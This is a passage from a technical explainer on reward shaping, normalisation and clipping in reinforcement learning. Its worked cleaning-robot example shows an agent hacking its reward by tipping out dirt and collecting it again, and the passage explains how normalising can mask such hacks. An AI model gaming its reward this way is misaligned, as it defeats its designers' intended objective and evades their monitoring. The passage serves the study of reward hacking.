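[γΦ(s₁) − Φ(s₀)] + γ[γΦ(s₂) − Φ(s₁)] + γ²[γΦ(s₃) − Φ(s₂)] = γ³Φ(s₃) − Φ(s₀)

The potentials of the states in between appear twice with opposite signs and cancel, so the total after T steps is γᵀΦ(s_T) − Φ(s₀). In a task that never ends, the first term shrinks to zero if γ is below 1 and the potentials are bounded. In a task that ends, the designer removes the first term by setting the potential of every terminal state to zero. Either way, only −Φ(s₀) remains, which depends only on where the agent starts. Every policy's expected return therefore shifts by the same amount, so their ranking stays the same.

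*A Unified Framework for Dynamic Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* (Bahrpeyma, 2026) points out that individual steps around a loop can still earn positive bonuses. The cancellation only ensures that no policy can raise its total by repeating the loop.

Ng and his co-authors also proved that any added reward without this form changes the best policy in at least one task. An engineer who knows the task may still be able to use a different bonus without changing the best policy. According to *Benchmarking Potential Based Rewards*, most successful reinforcement learning in robotics has used simpler bonuses that lack the guarantee. The designers had to rely on the robot's behaviour for evidence that these bonuses worked.

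The guarantee that potential-based shaping preserves the optimal policy can also easily fail. Müller and Kudenko (2025), in *Improving the Effectiveness of Potential-Based Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning*, note that the potential must be zero at the end of an episode, even when training cuts the episode off at a time limit. *Action-Dependent Optimality-Preserving Reward Shaping* (2025) describes a published method for converting any reward into a potential-based one. Later work showed that this method can alter the optimal policy.

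### Adding a constant to every step

Adding the same constant to every reward can reverse the ranking of two policies. Suppose an agent receives a reward of −1 per step until it reaches a goal, and can take a route of 3 steps or one of 10. The table shows the undiscounted returns.

| Change to each reward | Reward per step | 3-step route | 10-step route | Better route |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | −1 | −3 | −10 | Short |
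| Multiply by 2 | −2 | −6 | −20 | Short |
| Add 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | Neither |
| Add 2 | 1 | 3 | 10 | Long |

After the engineer adds 2 to every reward, the agent earns more the longer it takes to arrive, and it earns the most by never arriving. Subtracting a constant can cause the opposite error. If an agent earns 1 point for each step that it keeps a pole upright, subtracting 2 from every reward makes it best to drop the pole at once.

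The constant changes the ranking of policies because a longer episode collects it more times. If all episodes have the same length, every policy gains the same total and the constant is harmless. Language-model training that treats the whole reply as one action is an example. A constant is also harmless in a discounted task that never ends, where it adds c/(1 − γ) to every return.

The shaping theorem explains the difference. *Quantifying Differences in Reward Functions* (Gleave, Dennis and colleagues, 2020) notes that adding c to every reward is the same as shaping with a constant potential of c/(γ − 1), as do Müller and Kudenko. When episodes end, the potential must be zero at the terminal state, so the last step needs a correction. With c = 2 and γ = 0.99, the potential is −200 and the last step should earn an extra 200, but an engineer who just adds 2 to every reward gives it only an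 extra 2. With the correction, both routes gain exactly 200 in discounted bonuses.

Subtracting the average reward, a common step in normalising, carries the same risk. In this example the average is −1, so subtracting it makes every reward zero, as in the third row, and the agent has no reason to reach the goal.

### Increasing functions that reverse preferences

Applying a non-linear function such as the square root to each reward can change the ranking of policies, even when larger rewards stay larger. This is because policies are ranked by averages and sums of rewards, and the function can change the order of both.

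Taking the square root of every reward can change which option is best. An even chance of 0 or 10 is worth 5 on average, so it is better than a certain reward of 4. After the change, the gamble is worth about 1.58 on average and the certain reward is worth 2, so the preference reverses. The same can happen without chance. Rewards of 9 and then 0 add up to 9, and rewards of 4 and then 4 add up to 8, but their square roots add up to 3 and 4.

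When the agent makes a single choice and each option has a certain reward, applying an increasing function to the rewards can't change which option is best. The cleaning robot would still tip out its dirt, but the ranking of its other policies can change. A policy that tips one time in five and otherwise does nothing has an average reward of 20, compared with 12 for always cleaning hastily. Taking the square root of each reward first makes the averages 2 and about 3.46. Policies are usually random during training, so these changes in ranking can affect what the agent learns.

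According to *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2022), whether such a difference matters depends on how the reward is used. Someone who needs only an optimal policy can accept any reward with the same optimal policies as the true one, while preserving the full ranking of policies is a stricter requirement.

*STARC* (Skalse, Motwani and colleagues, 2023) shows that, in a given environment, two rewards rank all policies identically if and only if they differ by some combination of potential-based shaping, multiplication by a positive constant, and redistribution among next states. Redistribution means changing the rewards for the different outcomes of an action while keeping the action's expected reward the same. For example, if an action leads to two states with equal probability, rewards of 0 and 10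 can replace rewards of 5 and 5. Clipping is non-linear and in general is not such a combination.

### Why a harmless change cannot repair a reward

Full optimisation finds the policy with the highest expected return, so a change to the reward that preserves the ranking of policies does not change how the fully trained agent behaves. If the best policy under the proxy reward is bad by the intended objective, the agent will still learn it. The cleaning robot ends up with an intended value of −5 whether its reward for tipping is 100 or 50.

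A change that alters the ranking of policies creates a new proxy, whose best policy may be better or worse by the intended objective. It can be worse even when the change removes a known fault. For example, without the tipping option, the robot breaks vases. The engineer has to examine the new reward as carefully as the old one, starting by checking which behaviour now earns the most.

Real training never reaches full optimisation, so a change to the reward that preserves the ranking of policies can still have a large effect on a run of limited length. Potential-based shaping, for example, changes the path of learning even though the best policy stays the same. Wiewiora proved in *Potential-Based Shaping and Q-Value Initialization are Equivalent* that, for several common algorithms, this shaping produces the same updates as starting from different estimates of the actions' values.

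Müller and Kudenko show that an agent's initial value estimates can strongly affect how quickly it learns from a shaped reward. Their agent had to cross a 25-by-25 grid, and its reward was shaped with a potential equal to the true value of each state, which should be ideal guidance. It learned quickly when its initial estimates were 0.01, but did not converge within 100,000 training steps when they were −1 or 1.

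A change that leaves the best policy the same can therefore determine whether a run discovers a hack. If an engineer divides the robot's rewards by 100 and keeps the learning rate the same, basic policy-gradient updates become 100 times smaller, and training may end before the robot learns to tip out its dirt. But the robot will also be slower to learn careful cleaning. The protection probably won't survive longer training or a better optimiser, because the hack still earns more than the intended behaviour. In Pan and colleagues' experiments, larger networks found hacks that smaller ones had missed under the same reward. If hacking disappears after a change of scale, the engineer should check whether the agent has just learned less.

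### Why almost every proxy is hackable

A proxy might rank policies differently from the true reward and still be safe, if the two differ only where one scores two policies equally and the other doesn't. *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking* (Skalse et al.) calls such a pair of rewards unhackable, because no change of policy raises the value under one and lowers it under the other.

"Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking" illustrates hackability with a robot that can clean any combination of an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen, each with a true reward of 1. A proxy that gives a reward of 1 for the attic, 1 for the bedroom and 0 for the kitchen is unhackable if the robot's policy is deterministic, because whenever one set of rooms has a higher proxy reward than another, its true reward is at least as high. A proxy that rewards only the attic is hackable, because cleaning the attic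 alone has a higher proxy reward than cleaning the other two rooms but a lower true reward (1 rather than 2).

If the robot can choose at random, even the first proxy fails. Suppose one policy always cleans only the kitchen, for a proxy value of 0 and a true value of 1. Another has a 50% chance of cleaning only the attic and otherwise does nothing, for a proxy value of 0.5 and a true value of 0.5. The second policy scores higher on the proxy even though its true value is lower.

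The same happens with almost every pair of rewards, because expected return is linear in how often the agent takes each action in each state:

J(π) = Σ R(s, a) × (expected discounted number of times π takes a in s)

Adjusting the probabilities in a random policy can shift these counts slightly in any direction the environment allows. Unless the two rewards rank all policies identically, or one gives every policy the same total, some shift raises the total for one reward and lowers it for the other. This is still true among policies that are nearly optimal under the proxy, or nearly deterministic, because those sets also allow small shifts in every direction. Language models also sample their replies at random, and *Multi-Reward Hacking* (2026) applies the same definition to them.

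Non-trivial unhackable pairs exist for finite sets of policies, although *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) found that the original theorem omitted the condition that the policies' action counts must not all lie on a single line. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) proves a guarantee for just two policies, the trained policy and the reference policy. Unhackability then means that the proxy and the true reward do not rank the two policies in opposite orders. This is much weaker than safety over all policies, but it is close to the comparison that Laidlaw and colleagues use to decide whether hacking has occurred.

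Normalising or clipping a misspecified reward will therefore almost never make it unhackable. Such changes may still help, because one hackable proxy can be much safer than another. The definition of hackability treats a tiny loss and a disaster alike. It also counts behaviour that earns little proxy reward but has great true value, even when training is very unlikely to produce it. The paper that introduced the definition gives the example of a robot learning to wash dishes, which is very unlikely to solve climate change along the way. The paper suggests ignoring disagreements between the proxy and the true reward that involve only a small difference in true value, or weighting disagreements by how likely training is to encounter them.

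### Measuring the distance between two rewards

A distance between reward functions should measure how differently they rank policies. Comparing their raw values doesn't work, because multiplying a reward by 100 changes its values greatly but leaves the ranking the same. Multiplying a reward by 0.01 and by −0.01 gives two rewards with similar values that rank policies in opposite orders.

Gleave and colleagues' EPIC distance (Equivalent-Policy Invariant Comparison) compares two reward functions in two stages. It first converts each reward into a standard form that cancels any potential-based shaping, then calculates the correlation ρ between the standardised rewards over a chosen distribution of transitions (state, action and next state). The distance is √((1 − ρ)/2), which is 0 for equivalent rewards, about 0.71 for uncorrelated ones and 1 for exact opposites. Multiplying a reward by a positive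 constant doesn't change ρ, so it doesn't change the distance.

The distance depends heavily on the chosen distribution. For the cleaning robot's proxy and its intended values, it is 0.45 if the comparison omits tipping, 0.70 if it weights all four options by the reference policy's probabilities, and 0.92 if it weights them equally. Gleave and colleagues recommend broad coverage of plausible transitions, which would include tipping and so expose the proxy's fault. However, *Dynamics-Aware Comparison of Learned Reward Functions* (2022) argues that EPIC evaluates learned rewards on transitions outside their training data, where their values are inaccurate.

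A small EPIC distance limits the regret, which is the true return lost by optimising the wrong reward. The bound is loose, so it is useful only when the distance is very small. With a discount factor of 0.99, it multiplies the distance by at least 1,600 times the typical size of the reward, whereas a reward of 1 on every step adds up to a return of only 100.

STARC (Standardised Reward Comparison) is a family of distances that are also unaffected by redistributing reward among next states. A STARC distance is zero exactly when two rewards rank all policies in the same order. It gives upper and lower bounds on the worst-case regret, measured as a fraction of the gap between the best and worst policies. If the distance is small, switching to a policy with a higher proxy return cannot lose much true return. If it is large, at least one such switch loses a lot.

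Across 49,152 pairs of rewards in small random environments, one version of STARC had a correlation of 0.856 with the regret between optimal policies, compared with 0.778 for EPIC. Estimates in larger environments are less precise. In Reacher, a simulated robot-arm task, the estimated distance between a reward and a shaped copy of it was 0.90, although the true distance is zero. The estimate for the reversed reward was 1.71, so the method still ordered the rewards sensibly.

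Measuring misspecification this way requires the intended objective, which, as Gleave and colleagues acknowledge, is rarely available outside benchmarks. But an engineer considering a change to a reward has both the old and new versions and can estimate the distance between them. If the true STARC distance is zero, the change cannot repair the reward in the limit of full optimisation. A larger distance indicates how much the ranking of policies has changed, but not whether it has moved towards the intended objective.

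## Normalising rewards to keep training stable

Multiplying every reward by a positive constant leaves the optimal policy unchanged, but it can determine whether a neural network learns anything. Reward scales vary widely between tasks. In the Atari game Pong, rewards range from −1 to 1, while eating a ghost in Ms. Pac-Man can earn 1,600 points. Training one agent to play both games requires either a different learning rate for each or a way to bring their rewards to a common scale. Normalising rescales the rewards using statistics that the agent collects as it trains.

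### Why scale matters to a network

Many agents train a network to predict returns. The algorithm compares each prediction with a target and adjusts the network's weights in proportion to the error. In *Learning values across many orders of magnitude*, van Hasselt, Guez and colleagues (2016) worked out how these adjustments grow with the size of the targets.

Suppose the last layer multiplies a signal h from the earlier layers by a weight w, so the prediction is wh. Gradient descent changes w by an amount proportional to the error times h. If all the targets double, the errors and the changes to w also double, which is appropriate because w must end up twice as large.

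The change to a weight in an earlier layer is proportional to the error times the output weight w, because the earlier weight affects the prediction only through w. If rewards double, then once w has doubled to match the larger targets, the errors are also twice as large, so the change is four times as large. The earlier layers don't need this larger change, because w already gives the prediction the right scale. If rewards are 1,000 times larger, updates to the earlier layers become a million times larger. Updates of that size can move a deep network's weights to values that produce high errors, and a learning rate low enough to prevent this may be far too low for another task.

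The right learning rate can also change within a single run, because a policy earns more reward as it improves, so the targets grow. *Return-based Scaling* (Schaul, Ostrovski and colleagues, 2021) found that an agent's prediction losses could differ by ten orders of magnitude between Atari games, and could rise or fall substantially during training on one game.

Hessel, van Hasselt and colleagues (2019) isolated the effect of reward scale in a small experiment, reported in *On Inductive Biases in Deep Reinforcement Learning*. An agent started in the middle of a chain of nine states. It lost 1 point for moving left, gained a small reward for moving right, and gained 9 more points for reaching the right-hand end. They multiplied all the rewards by a constant, trained 20 copies of the agent for 5,000 steps at each scale, and converted the results back to the original units. The plain agent's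 performance fell rapidly when the constant was much smaller or larger than 1, although the best policy was always to go right. An agent that normalised its targets with Pop-Art, explained below, did better across several orders of magnitude. The plain agent stored its estimates in a table and had no earlier layers, so updates that grow only in proportion to the rewards were enough to spoil learning. In a problem this small, retuning the learning rate for each scale would also have worked.

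### Dividing by the spread of returns

The most common form of normalisation comes from the code for proximal policy optimisation (PPO). Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues (2020), in *Implementation Matters in Deep Policy Gradients*, describe the procedure, which runs at every step:

1. Update a rolling sum of past rewards, Sₜ = γSₜ₋₁ + rₜ, where rₜ is the new reward and γ the discount factor.
2. Add Sₜ to a running record of the mean and standard deviation of all such sums.
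3. Divide rₜ by that standard deviation and pass the result to the learning algorithm.

The code doesn't subtract the mean from the reward. Zero rewards therefore stay zero, penalties stay negative, and long episodes don't gain or lose a constant at every step.

The rolling sum adds up past rewards and a return adds up future ones, but the two usually have a similar spread. Dividing rewards by the spread of the rolling sums therefore brings returns to a standard size and makes individual rewards much smaller. If rewards are independent with a standard deviation of 1, and γ is 0.99, the rolling sum has a standard deviation of about 7.1, so the scaled rewards have a standard deviation of 0.14.

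Two popular software libraries, Gymnasium and Stable-Baselines3, include this kind of scaling. PPO code usually then clips the scaled reward to between −10 and 10, although ICLR Blog Track's *The 37 Implementation Details of Proximal Policy Optimization* (2022) found no clear evidence that this clipping helps.

Engstrom and colleagues tested reward scaling along with three other details of the PPO code: a particular way of setting the initial weights, a declining learning rate, and a limit on changes to the value estimates. They tested all 16 combinations of these details on two simulated walking robots, Humanoid and Walker2d. For each combination, they searched for the best learning rate and trained five agents with different random seeds. Only agents with reward scaling reached the highest scores, and the same was true of the weight-setting method and the declining learning rate.

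*Revisiting Design Choices in Proximal Policy Optimization* (2020) found that reward scaling more than doubled the average reward on the robots Humanoid, Walker and one-legged Hopper. Engstrom and colleagues found that the full set of PPO's code-level details, including reward scaling, improved scores on these robots by only 17 to 20 per cent. However, they tuned the learning rate separately for the version without the details, which may have made up for some of the missing scaling.

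*Revisiting Design Choices in Proximal Policy Optimization* found that dividing rewards by a fixed constant worked as well as dividing by the running standard deviation. An engineer who knows the size of the rewards in advance can therefore get the benefit of normalisation without statistics that change during training.

Scaling rewards this way doesn't help in every kind of training. *Secrets of RLHF in Large Language Models Part I* (2023) applied the same scaling to PPO for language models, and training went much the same with and without it. PPO normally also standardises the advantages within each small batch, so scaling the rewards may make little difference when a reward model's scores already have a moderate range.

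### Pop-Art: normalising the targets

If a network predicts values normalised with running statistics, every change to those statistics changes the unnormalised values its outputs represent, including those for states the agent hasn't visited recently. Van Hasselt and colleagues designed Pop-Art ("Preserving Outputs Precisely, while Adaptively Rescaling Targets") to prevent this.

When a new target Y arrives, the algorithm updates two moving averages, one of the targets and one of their squares, and calculates the standard deviation from them:

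μ_new = (1 − β)μ + βY

ν_new = (1 − β)ν + βY²

σ_new = √(ν_new − μ_new²)

The step size β determines how quickly the statistics follow recent data. The network learns to predict the normalised target (Y − μ_new)/σ_new. The algorithm converts the network's output back to the original units by multiplying it by σ and adding μ.

Before it trains on the new target, the algorithm adjusts the weights w and the bias b of the last layer to cancel the change in the statistics:

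w_new = (σ/σ_new) × w

b_new = (σb + μ − μ_new)/σ_new

Suppose μ is 10 and σ is 2, and for some state the weights contribute 1.5 to the output and the bias 0.5. The network's output is 2, so its prediction in the original units is 2 × 2 + 10 = 14. A large target then moves μ to 20 and σ to 10. After the adjustment, the weights contribute 0.3 and the bias −0.9, so the output is −0.6 and the prediction is 10 × (−0.6) + 20, which is still 14.

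Pop-Art subtracts a mean from the value function's training targets and adds it back to each prediction before using it. Subtracting a mean from the rewards could change the agent's objective, but Pop-Art leaves the rewards unchanged.

The method also keeps every normalised target between −√((1 − β)/β) and +√((1 − β)/β), however large the original target is. With β = 0.0001, the limit is just under 100 in either direction. The limit holds because the algorithm updates its statistics with each target before normalising it, so a very large target also increases the standard deviation it is divided by.

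Van Hasselt and colleagues first tested Pop-Art on a prediction task with rare, very large targets. A small network had to convert binary numbers between 0 and 1,023 into decimal values, but every thousandth example had the answer 65,535. Without normalisation, the best learning rate was low enough to limit the disruption from these examples, but the network barely improved between them. Normalising without adjusting the last layer allowed a learning rate ten times higher, but errors on the smaller numbers jumped after each large target. Pop-Art, which also adjusts the last layer, used the same higher rate and had much lower errors.

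The main experiment measured the size of the updates on 57 Atari games. The researchers trained Double DQN, an algorithm that learns the value of each action, in three versions: with raw rewards, with rewards and prediction errors clipped to between −1 and 1, and with raw rewards and Pop-Art. For each game they recorded the median gradient norm, the typical overall size of the gradient during training. The table gives the range that contained 95 per cent of these medians.

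| Version | Range of median gradient norms |
|---|---|
| Raw rewards | More than six orders of magnitude |
| Clipping | Almost four orders of magnitude |
| Pop-Art | Less than two orders of magnitude (roughly 1 to 20) |

With raw rewards, any single learning rate is far too high for some games or far too low for others. Pop-Art removes most of this variation between games. The agent using it scored about as well overall as the one trained with clipped rewards, although the two played some games quite differently.

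Hessel and colleagues repeated the comparison with A2C, an algorithm that trains a policy and value estimates together, using eight seeds per game. The agent with raw rewards did very badly, even though it limited the size of its gradients and used an optimiser that adapts the step for each weight. Pop-Art improved the results greatly, but clipping did better. The researchers then applied a full set of adaptive components, including Pop-Art, to 28 simulated control tasks without retuning. The adaptive agent beat one using fixed rules designed for Atari, but the two differed in several components, so the result provides little evidence about Pop-Art on its own. Rewards in those tasks were already between 0 and 1, so clipping would not have distorted them.

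### Return-based scaling

Schaul and colleagues wanted a method with no settings to tune and no changes to the network's weights. Theirs divides the temporal-difference error, which is the gap between a value estimate and its target:

δ = r + γV(s′) − V(s)

Here V(s) is the estimated value of the current state and V(s′) that of the next. The scale is an estimate of how much these errors vary early in training:

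σ² = Var(R) + Var(γ) × E[G²]

where R is the reward, G the return and E[G²] the average squared return. The discount factor has a variance because the algorithm treats it as zero on the last step of an episode. The second term therefore allows for the large error that occurs when an episode ends and the expected future rewards disappear.

Simpler formulas fail in some cases. Suppose an agent earns 1 point on every step of a 100-step episode, with a discount factor of 0.99. The standard deviation of its rewards is zero, so we can't divide by it, even though the agent's returns range from 1 to about 63. Return-based scaling gives σ ≈ 4.1. Dividing by the standard deviation of the returns would also work here, but it doesn't account for their order, and returns that change smoothly are much easier to predict than the same returns shuffled. Dividing by the agent's actual prediction errors amplifies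 the remaining noise as predictions improve and the errors shrink.

Schaul and colleagues tested their method on 57 Atari games with a billion frames of training each. The method made no meaningful difference for an agent with a single set of value estimates. They attribute this mainly to Adam, an optimiser that divides each weight's update by a running measure of its recent gradients.

Scaling greatly improved an agent whose single network learned ten sets of value estimates at once, for five discount factors and for both clipped and raw rewards. Without scaling, losses typically differed by a factor of about 100 between discount factors, and by even more between clipped and raw rewards. The larger losses dominated training, and the agent did no better than the simple one. Such differences in loss size may also explain why Hessel and colleagues' A2C agent needed normalisation despite its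 adaptive optimiser. A2C trains a policy alongside its value estimates, and large value errors can outweigh the policy's part of the update. However, the Atari comparison by Schaul and colleagues used only one seed per game.

### Subtracting the average reward

Dividing rewards by a standard deviation does not remove a constant that they all share. In the Atari game Skiing, the agent receives a large negative reward at each step, while its network's predictions start near zero. Schaul and colleagues found that the average prediction could take 500 million frames to become accurate. When they started the predictions at the average return instead, performance improved sooner.

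Naik, Wan and colleagues (2024), in *Reward Centering*, propose a more general remedy for continuing tasks, which have no episodes and never end. The value of a state in such a task is approximately

average reward/(1 − γ) + the state's advantage or disadvantage relative to others

Only the part of a state's value that differs between states helps the agent choose between actions, but the part shared by all states can be far larger. In a cycle of three states where one transition gives a reward of 3 and the others give 0, the average reward is 1 per step. With γ = 0.99, the states' values are 101.01, 98.99 and 99.99. A network must learn the shared 100 for every state before it can reliably tell them apart. Subtracting the average reward from each reward leaves values of 1.01, −1.01 and −0.01.

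The simplest version keeps a running average of the rewards and subtracts it from each new one. This works when the agent learns about the policy it is following. Some algorithms learn about one policy while acting with another, so the running average describes the wrong policy. Naik and colleagues instead adjust the average using the temporal-difference error. If rewards plus future values keep exceeding the estimates, the average rises.

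They tested centring on a task in which an agent accepts or rejects jobs for a group of servers. With γ = 0.99, the ordinary algorithm learned values of about 268 for the states it visited late in training. With γ = 0.999, these values should have been roughly ten times larger but reached only 1,434, which suggests the agent was still learning the shared constant when training stopped. With centring, the corresponding values were 0.42 and 0.51, and performance no longer fell as γ approached 1.

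Adding the same constant to every reward can make learning much worse. *An Empirical Study of Deep Reinforcement Learning in Continuing Tasks* (Wan, Korenkevych and Zhu, 2025) tested four common algorithms on 15 continuing robot tasks with 100 added to every reward, using ten runs each. This doesn't change the best policy in such tasks, but with γ = 0.99 it adds 10,000 to the value of every state. On HalfCheetah, a running robot that restarts when it flips over, the four algorithms lost between 55 and 96 per cent of their advantage over a random policy. On Ant, a four-legged robot, two of them did worse than a random policy.

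Centring removed this harm completely. It also helped without an added constant, with average gains of 9 per cent for PPO, 22 per cent for TD3, 51 per cent for DDPG and 158 per cent for SAC (the last three are algorithms for continuous control). SAC's average comes almost entirely from one task, a swimming robot, where the gain was 2,273 per cent. Its average gain across the other 14 tasks was about 7 per cent.

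Centring is suitable only for continuing tasks. When episodes vary in length, subtracting the average reward can change the best policy, as it did for the agent that no longer had an incentive to reach the goal.

Recent work uses both kinds of normalisation. *HEPPO-GAE* (2025), a version of PPO designed for efficient hardware, standardises rewards with a running mean and standard deviation. *A Differentiated Reward Method for Reinforcement Learning based Multi-Vehicle Cooperative Decision-Making Algorithms* (2025) centres rewards when training groups of vehicles. The 2026 language-model experiment with the faulty digit checker instead normalised rewards within groups of answers to the same prompt.

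### The cleaning robot's rewards after normalising

None of these methods makes a misspecified reward more accurate. The table shows the cleaning robot's rewards standardised by subtracting a mean and dividing by a standard deviation. These two statistics are calculated in three ways: counting the four options equally, weighting them by the reference policy's probabilities, and weighting them by the probabilities of a later policy that tips half the time and otherwise cleans carefully.

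| Option | Raw reward | Equal weights | Reference policy | Tipping half the time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean carefully | 10 | −0.51 | 0.07 | −1.00 |
| Clean hastily and break a vase | 12 | −0.46 | 0.27 | −0.96 |
| Tip the dirt out and collect it again | 100 | 1.72 | 9.02 | 1.00 |
| Do nothing | 0 | −0.76 | −0.92 | −1.22 |

The worst option by the intended objective has the highest reward in every column, and breaking a vase still earns more than cleaning carefully. Normalising may even help the robot learn to tip. If the raw reward of 100 made updates so large that training failed, the robot will learn the hack more reliably once training is stable.

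Normalising rewards also makes the hack harder to notice. When the robot tips half the time, its average raw reward is 55, up from 9.28 under the reference policy, and an engineer would probably investigate the increase. But the average normalised reward is zero under both policies, and the normalised reward for tipping falls from 9.02 to 1.00. Engineers should therefore log raw rewards even when the agent trains on normalised ones.

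### Statistics that drift

Running statistics change as the policy changes, so the same action can receive different normalised rewards at different times. According to the Gymnasium documentation, scaling will be wrong when the normaliser is new or the policy has changed recently. Resuming a run without its saved statistics changes the size of every reward at once. Stable-Baselines3 can save the statistics with the model and freeze them during evaluation.

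Drift also changes the strength of any penalty outside the normalised reward. If the robot's objective divides its reward by a running standard deviation σ and then subtracts β × KL, the penalty's coefficient in units of raw reward is βσ. As the robot goes from the reference policy to tipping half the time, σ rises from about 10 to 45, so the penalty becomes about 4.5 times as strong. If the statistics follow recent data, σ falls again as the robot settles into this wrong behaviour, and the penalty weakens.

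### Rare rewards that shrink the others

After normalisation, a single extreme reward can make all the ordinary rewards nearly the same. Without tipping, the rewards for the robot's three other options, weighted equally, have a standard deviation of 5.2, so breaking a vase is worth 0.38 standard deviations more than careful cleaning. Including tipping raises the standard deviation to 40.4 and reduces that difference to 0.05 standard deviations. The difference between careful cleaning and doing nothing, which the robot needs to learn from, shrinks by the same factor of about eight.

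An outlier can distort running statistics for a long time. Suppose Pop-Art has been tracking targets with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, with β = 0.0001, when a target of 1,000,000 arrives. The standard deviation jumps to about 10,000, so a difference of 1 between two ordinary targets becomes 0.0001 after normalisation. After 180,000 more ordinary targets, the standard deviation is still about 1.6. With a larger β, the outlier's influence would fade sooner, but the scale would change more abruptly.

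In the Atari game Asterix, the score counter returns to zero at one million, which gives the agent a reward of −1,000,000. Schaul and colleagues found that when an agent used Pop-Art, the scale of its losses jumped sharply and its performance repeatedly collapsed. Return-based scaling, which uses all the data since training began, stayed stable.

Another option is to ignore the extremes when calculating the scale. DreamerV3, an agent designed to work across many tasks, divides returns by the range between their 5th and 95th percentiles. *Reward Scale Robustness for Proximal Policy Optimization via DreamerV3 Tricks* (2023) added this and several related techniques to PPO. Without reward clipping, the techniques recovered most of the performance that clipping provides.

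For the robot's reference policy, the percentile range runs from 0 to 12, because tipping accounts for only 1 per cent of choices. Careful cleaning then earns 0.83 and doing nothing earns 0, a difference large enough to learn from. But tipping earns 8.3, which pushes the robot very strongly towards this hack whenever it tries it.

### Normalising the parts of a reward separately

Many rewards are sums of several terms. Normalising each term separately, so that none dominates, replaces the designer's weights with new ones that depend on how often each event happens.

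Suppose the robot's designers add a penalty of 10 for breaking a vase. Hasty cleaning is then worth 12 − 10 = 2, its intended value. Under the reference policy, the standard deviation is 10.06 for the dirt reward and 3.92 for the vase penalty. If the engineer divides each term by its standard deviation before adding them, careful cleaning is worth 0.99 and hasty cleaning is worth 1.19 − 2.55 = −1.36. Hasty cleaning now ranks below doing nothing, although the designers consider it slightly better.

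The weights also change as the robot learns. When it breaks a vase one time in a hundred, the penalty's standard deviation is about 1, and each broken vase subtracts about 10 normalised points instead of 2.55. The size of the penalty the designers chose has no effect, because setting it at 1,000 would have made its standard deviation 100 times larger and left the normalised penalty the same.

Pan and colleagues call this error misweighting, and here the normaliser introduces it into a reward whose vase penalty was right. Adding the terms first and normalising the total keeps their relative weights. Separate scaling worked for Schaul and colleagues because their ten sets of estimates were separate predictions that the agent never added into one reward.

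## Clipping rewards and what the clipped agent learns instead

Unlike normalising, clipping discards the relative sizes of rewards outside its range. The best-known example is DQN (deep Q-network), an agent that used a deep neural network to learn Atari games. Castro (2025), in *The Formalism-Implementation Gap in Reinforcement Learning Research*, explains that DQN's designers clipped all rewards to between −1 and 1 because scores vary widely between games. This let them use the same settings, such as the learning rate, for every game.

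*Playing Atari with Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2013), which describes an earlier version of the agent, replaced every positive reward with 1 and every negative reward with −1. The two rules give the same result on Atari, where scores are whole numbers, but they can differ elsewhere. For example, a reward of 0.01 is unchanged by clipping but becomes 1 under the earlier rule. The researchers changed the rewards only during training and evaluated the agent on the real scores. They warned that this could hurt performance, because the agent could no longer tell large rewards from small ones.

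Under either rule, the agent's return is the number of times it gains points minus the number of times it loses them. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) notes that the agent therefore learns to maximise the frequency of positive events rather than their total value. Castro adds that clipping makes rewards partly unobservable, since the agent receives the same reward for gaining 1 point as for gaining 1,000, even in very different game situations.

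### Three small cases

The table shows undiscounted returns before and after clipping rewards to between −1 and 1.

| Rewards | Raw return | Clipped return |
|---|---|---|
| Ten rewards of 1 | 10 | 10 |
| One reward of 100 | 100 | 1 |
| Two rewards of 1 and one of −100 | −98 | 1 |
| A reward of 1 on each of 100 steps | 100 | 100 |

If an agent can collect either ten rewards of 1 or a single reward of 100, clipping rewards at 1 reverses its preference, because the single reward falls from 100 to 1 while the ten smaller ones still total 10.

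Clipping can also lead an agent to accept a disastrous loss for the sake of small gains. Two small gains followed by a loss of 100 are worse than doing nothing, which earns 0. After clipping, the same sequence is worth 1, so the agent prefers it to doing nothing.

Atari agents have some protection against this, because mistakes often lose them a life. Pohlen, Piot and colleagues (2018) note in *Observe and Look Further* that most researchers end the training episode when the agent loses a life, which makes it avoid risks. The agent loses all the rewards it would have collected later, and clipping individual rewards doesn't cap that loss. But if a designer penalises a crash with a reward of −100, clipping it to −1 removes 99 per cent of the penalty.

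Clipping doesn't change the reward from a loop that earns 1 point per step, but it can make a bonus for finishing too small to compete with the loop. In the earlier boat-race example, circling forever had a return of about 10.5, and a finishing bonus of about 78 points would have matched it. With clipping, a bonus of any size counts as at most 1, which is discounted to 0.13 at the start because the finish is 200 steps away.

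### The cleaning robot with a ceiling of 10

With a ceiling of 10, the cleaning robot earns 10 for cleaning carefully, 10 for breaking a vase, 10 for tipping out the dirt and 0 for doing nothing. A robot that chose equally among the three tied options would have an average intended value of 2.33, compared with 6.33 for the reference policy. A robot that always acted but otherwise kept the reference policy's proportions would average 7.91. Both robots earn the same clipped reward, so the outcome of training depends on where it starts and on chance.

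No ceiling makes careful cleaning the single best option, because clipping can make two different rewards equal but can't reverse their order. Any positive ceiling below 10 produces the same three-way tie. With a ceiling of 11, breaking a vase and tipping out the dirt tie for the highest reward, and their average intended value is −1.5.

The order of scaling and clipping also matters. PPO code usually scales rewards first, then clips them at 10. If the engineer scales by the standard deviation under the reference policy, the reward for tipping becomes 100/10.06 = 9.94. This is just inside the limit, so clipping changes nothing.

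### Clipped bonuses can make loops pay

Potential-based shaping prevents an agent from accumulating bonuses by going in a loop, because the bonuses around the loop cancel. Clipping the bonuses can undo this. Suppose a mistake lowers the potential by 0.6 in one turn, and the agent repairs it over two turns that each raise the potential by 0.3. Without discounting, the bonuses add up to zero. Clipping them to between −0.3 and 0.3 means the agent loses only 0.3 for the mistake but still gains 0.6 for the repair, a net gain of 0.3 each time it repeats the loop.

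*Dependency-Aware Reward Shaping for Agentic Reinforcement Learning* (2026) trains language-model agents with a shaping reward clipped at 0.3. Clipping changed the reward on only 0.4 to 5.2 per cent of turns, but the paper doesn't claim that the clipped reward preserves the optimal policy or is immune to exploitation. It counts break-and-repair cycles during training, a sensible precaution because an agent could learn to seek out the few turns where clipping applies.

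### What happened when researchers removed clipping

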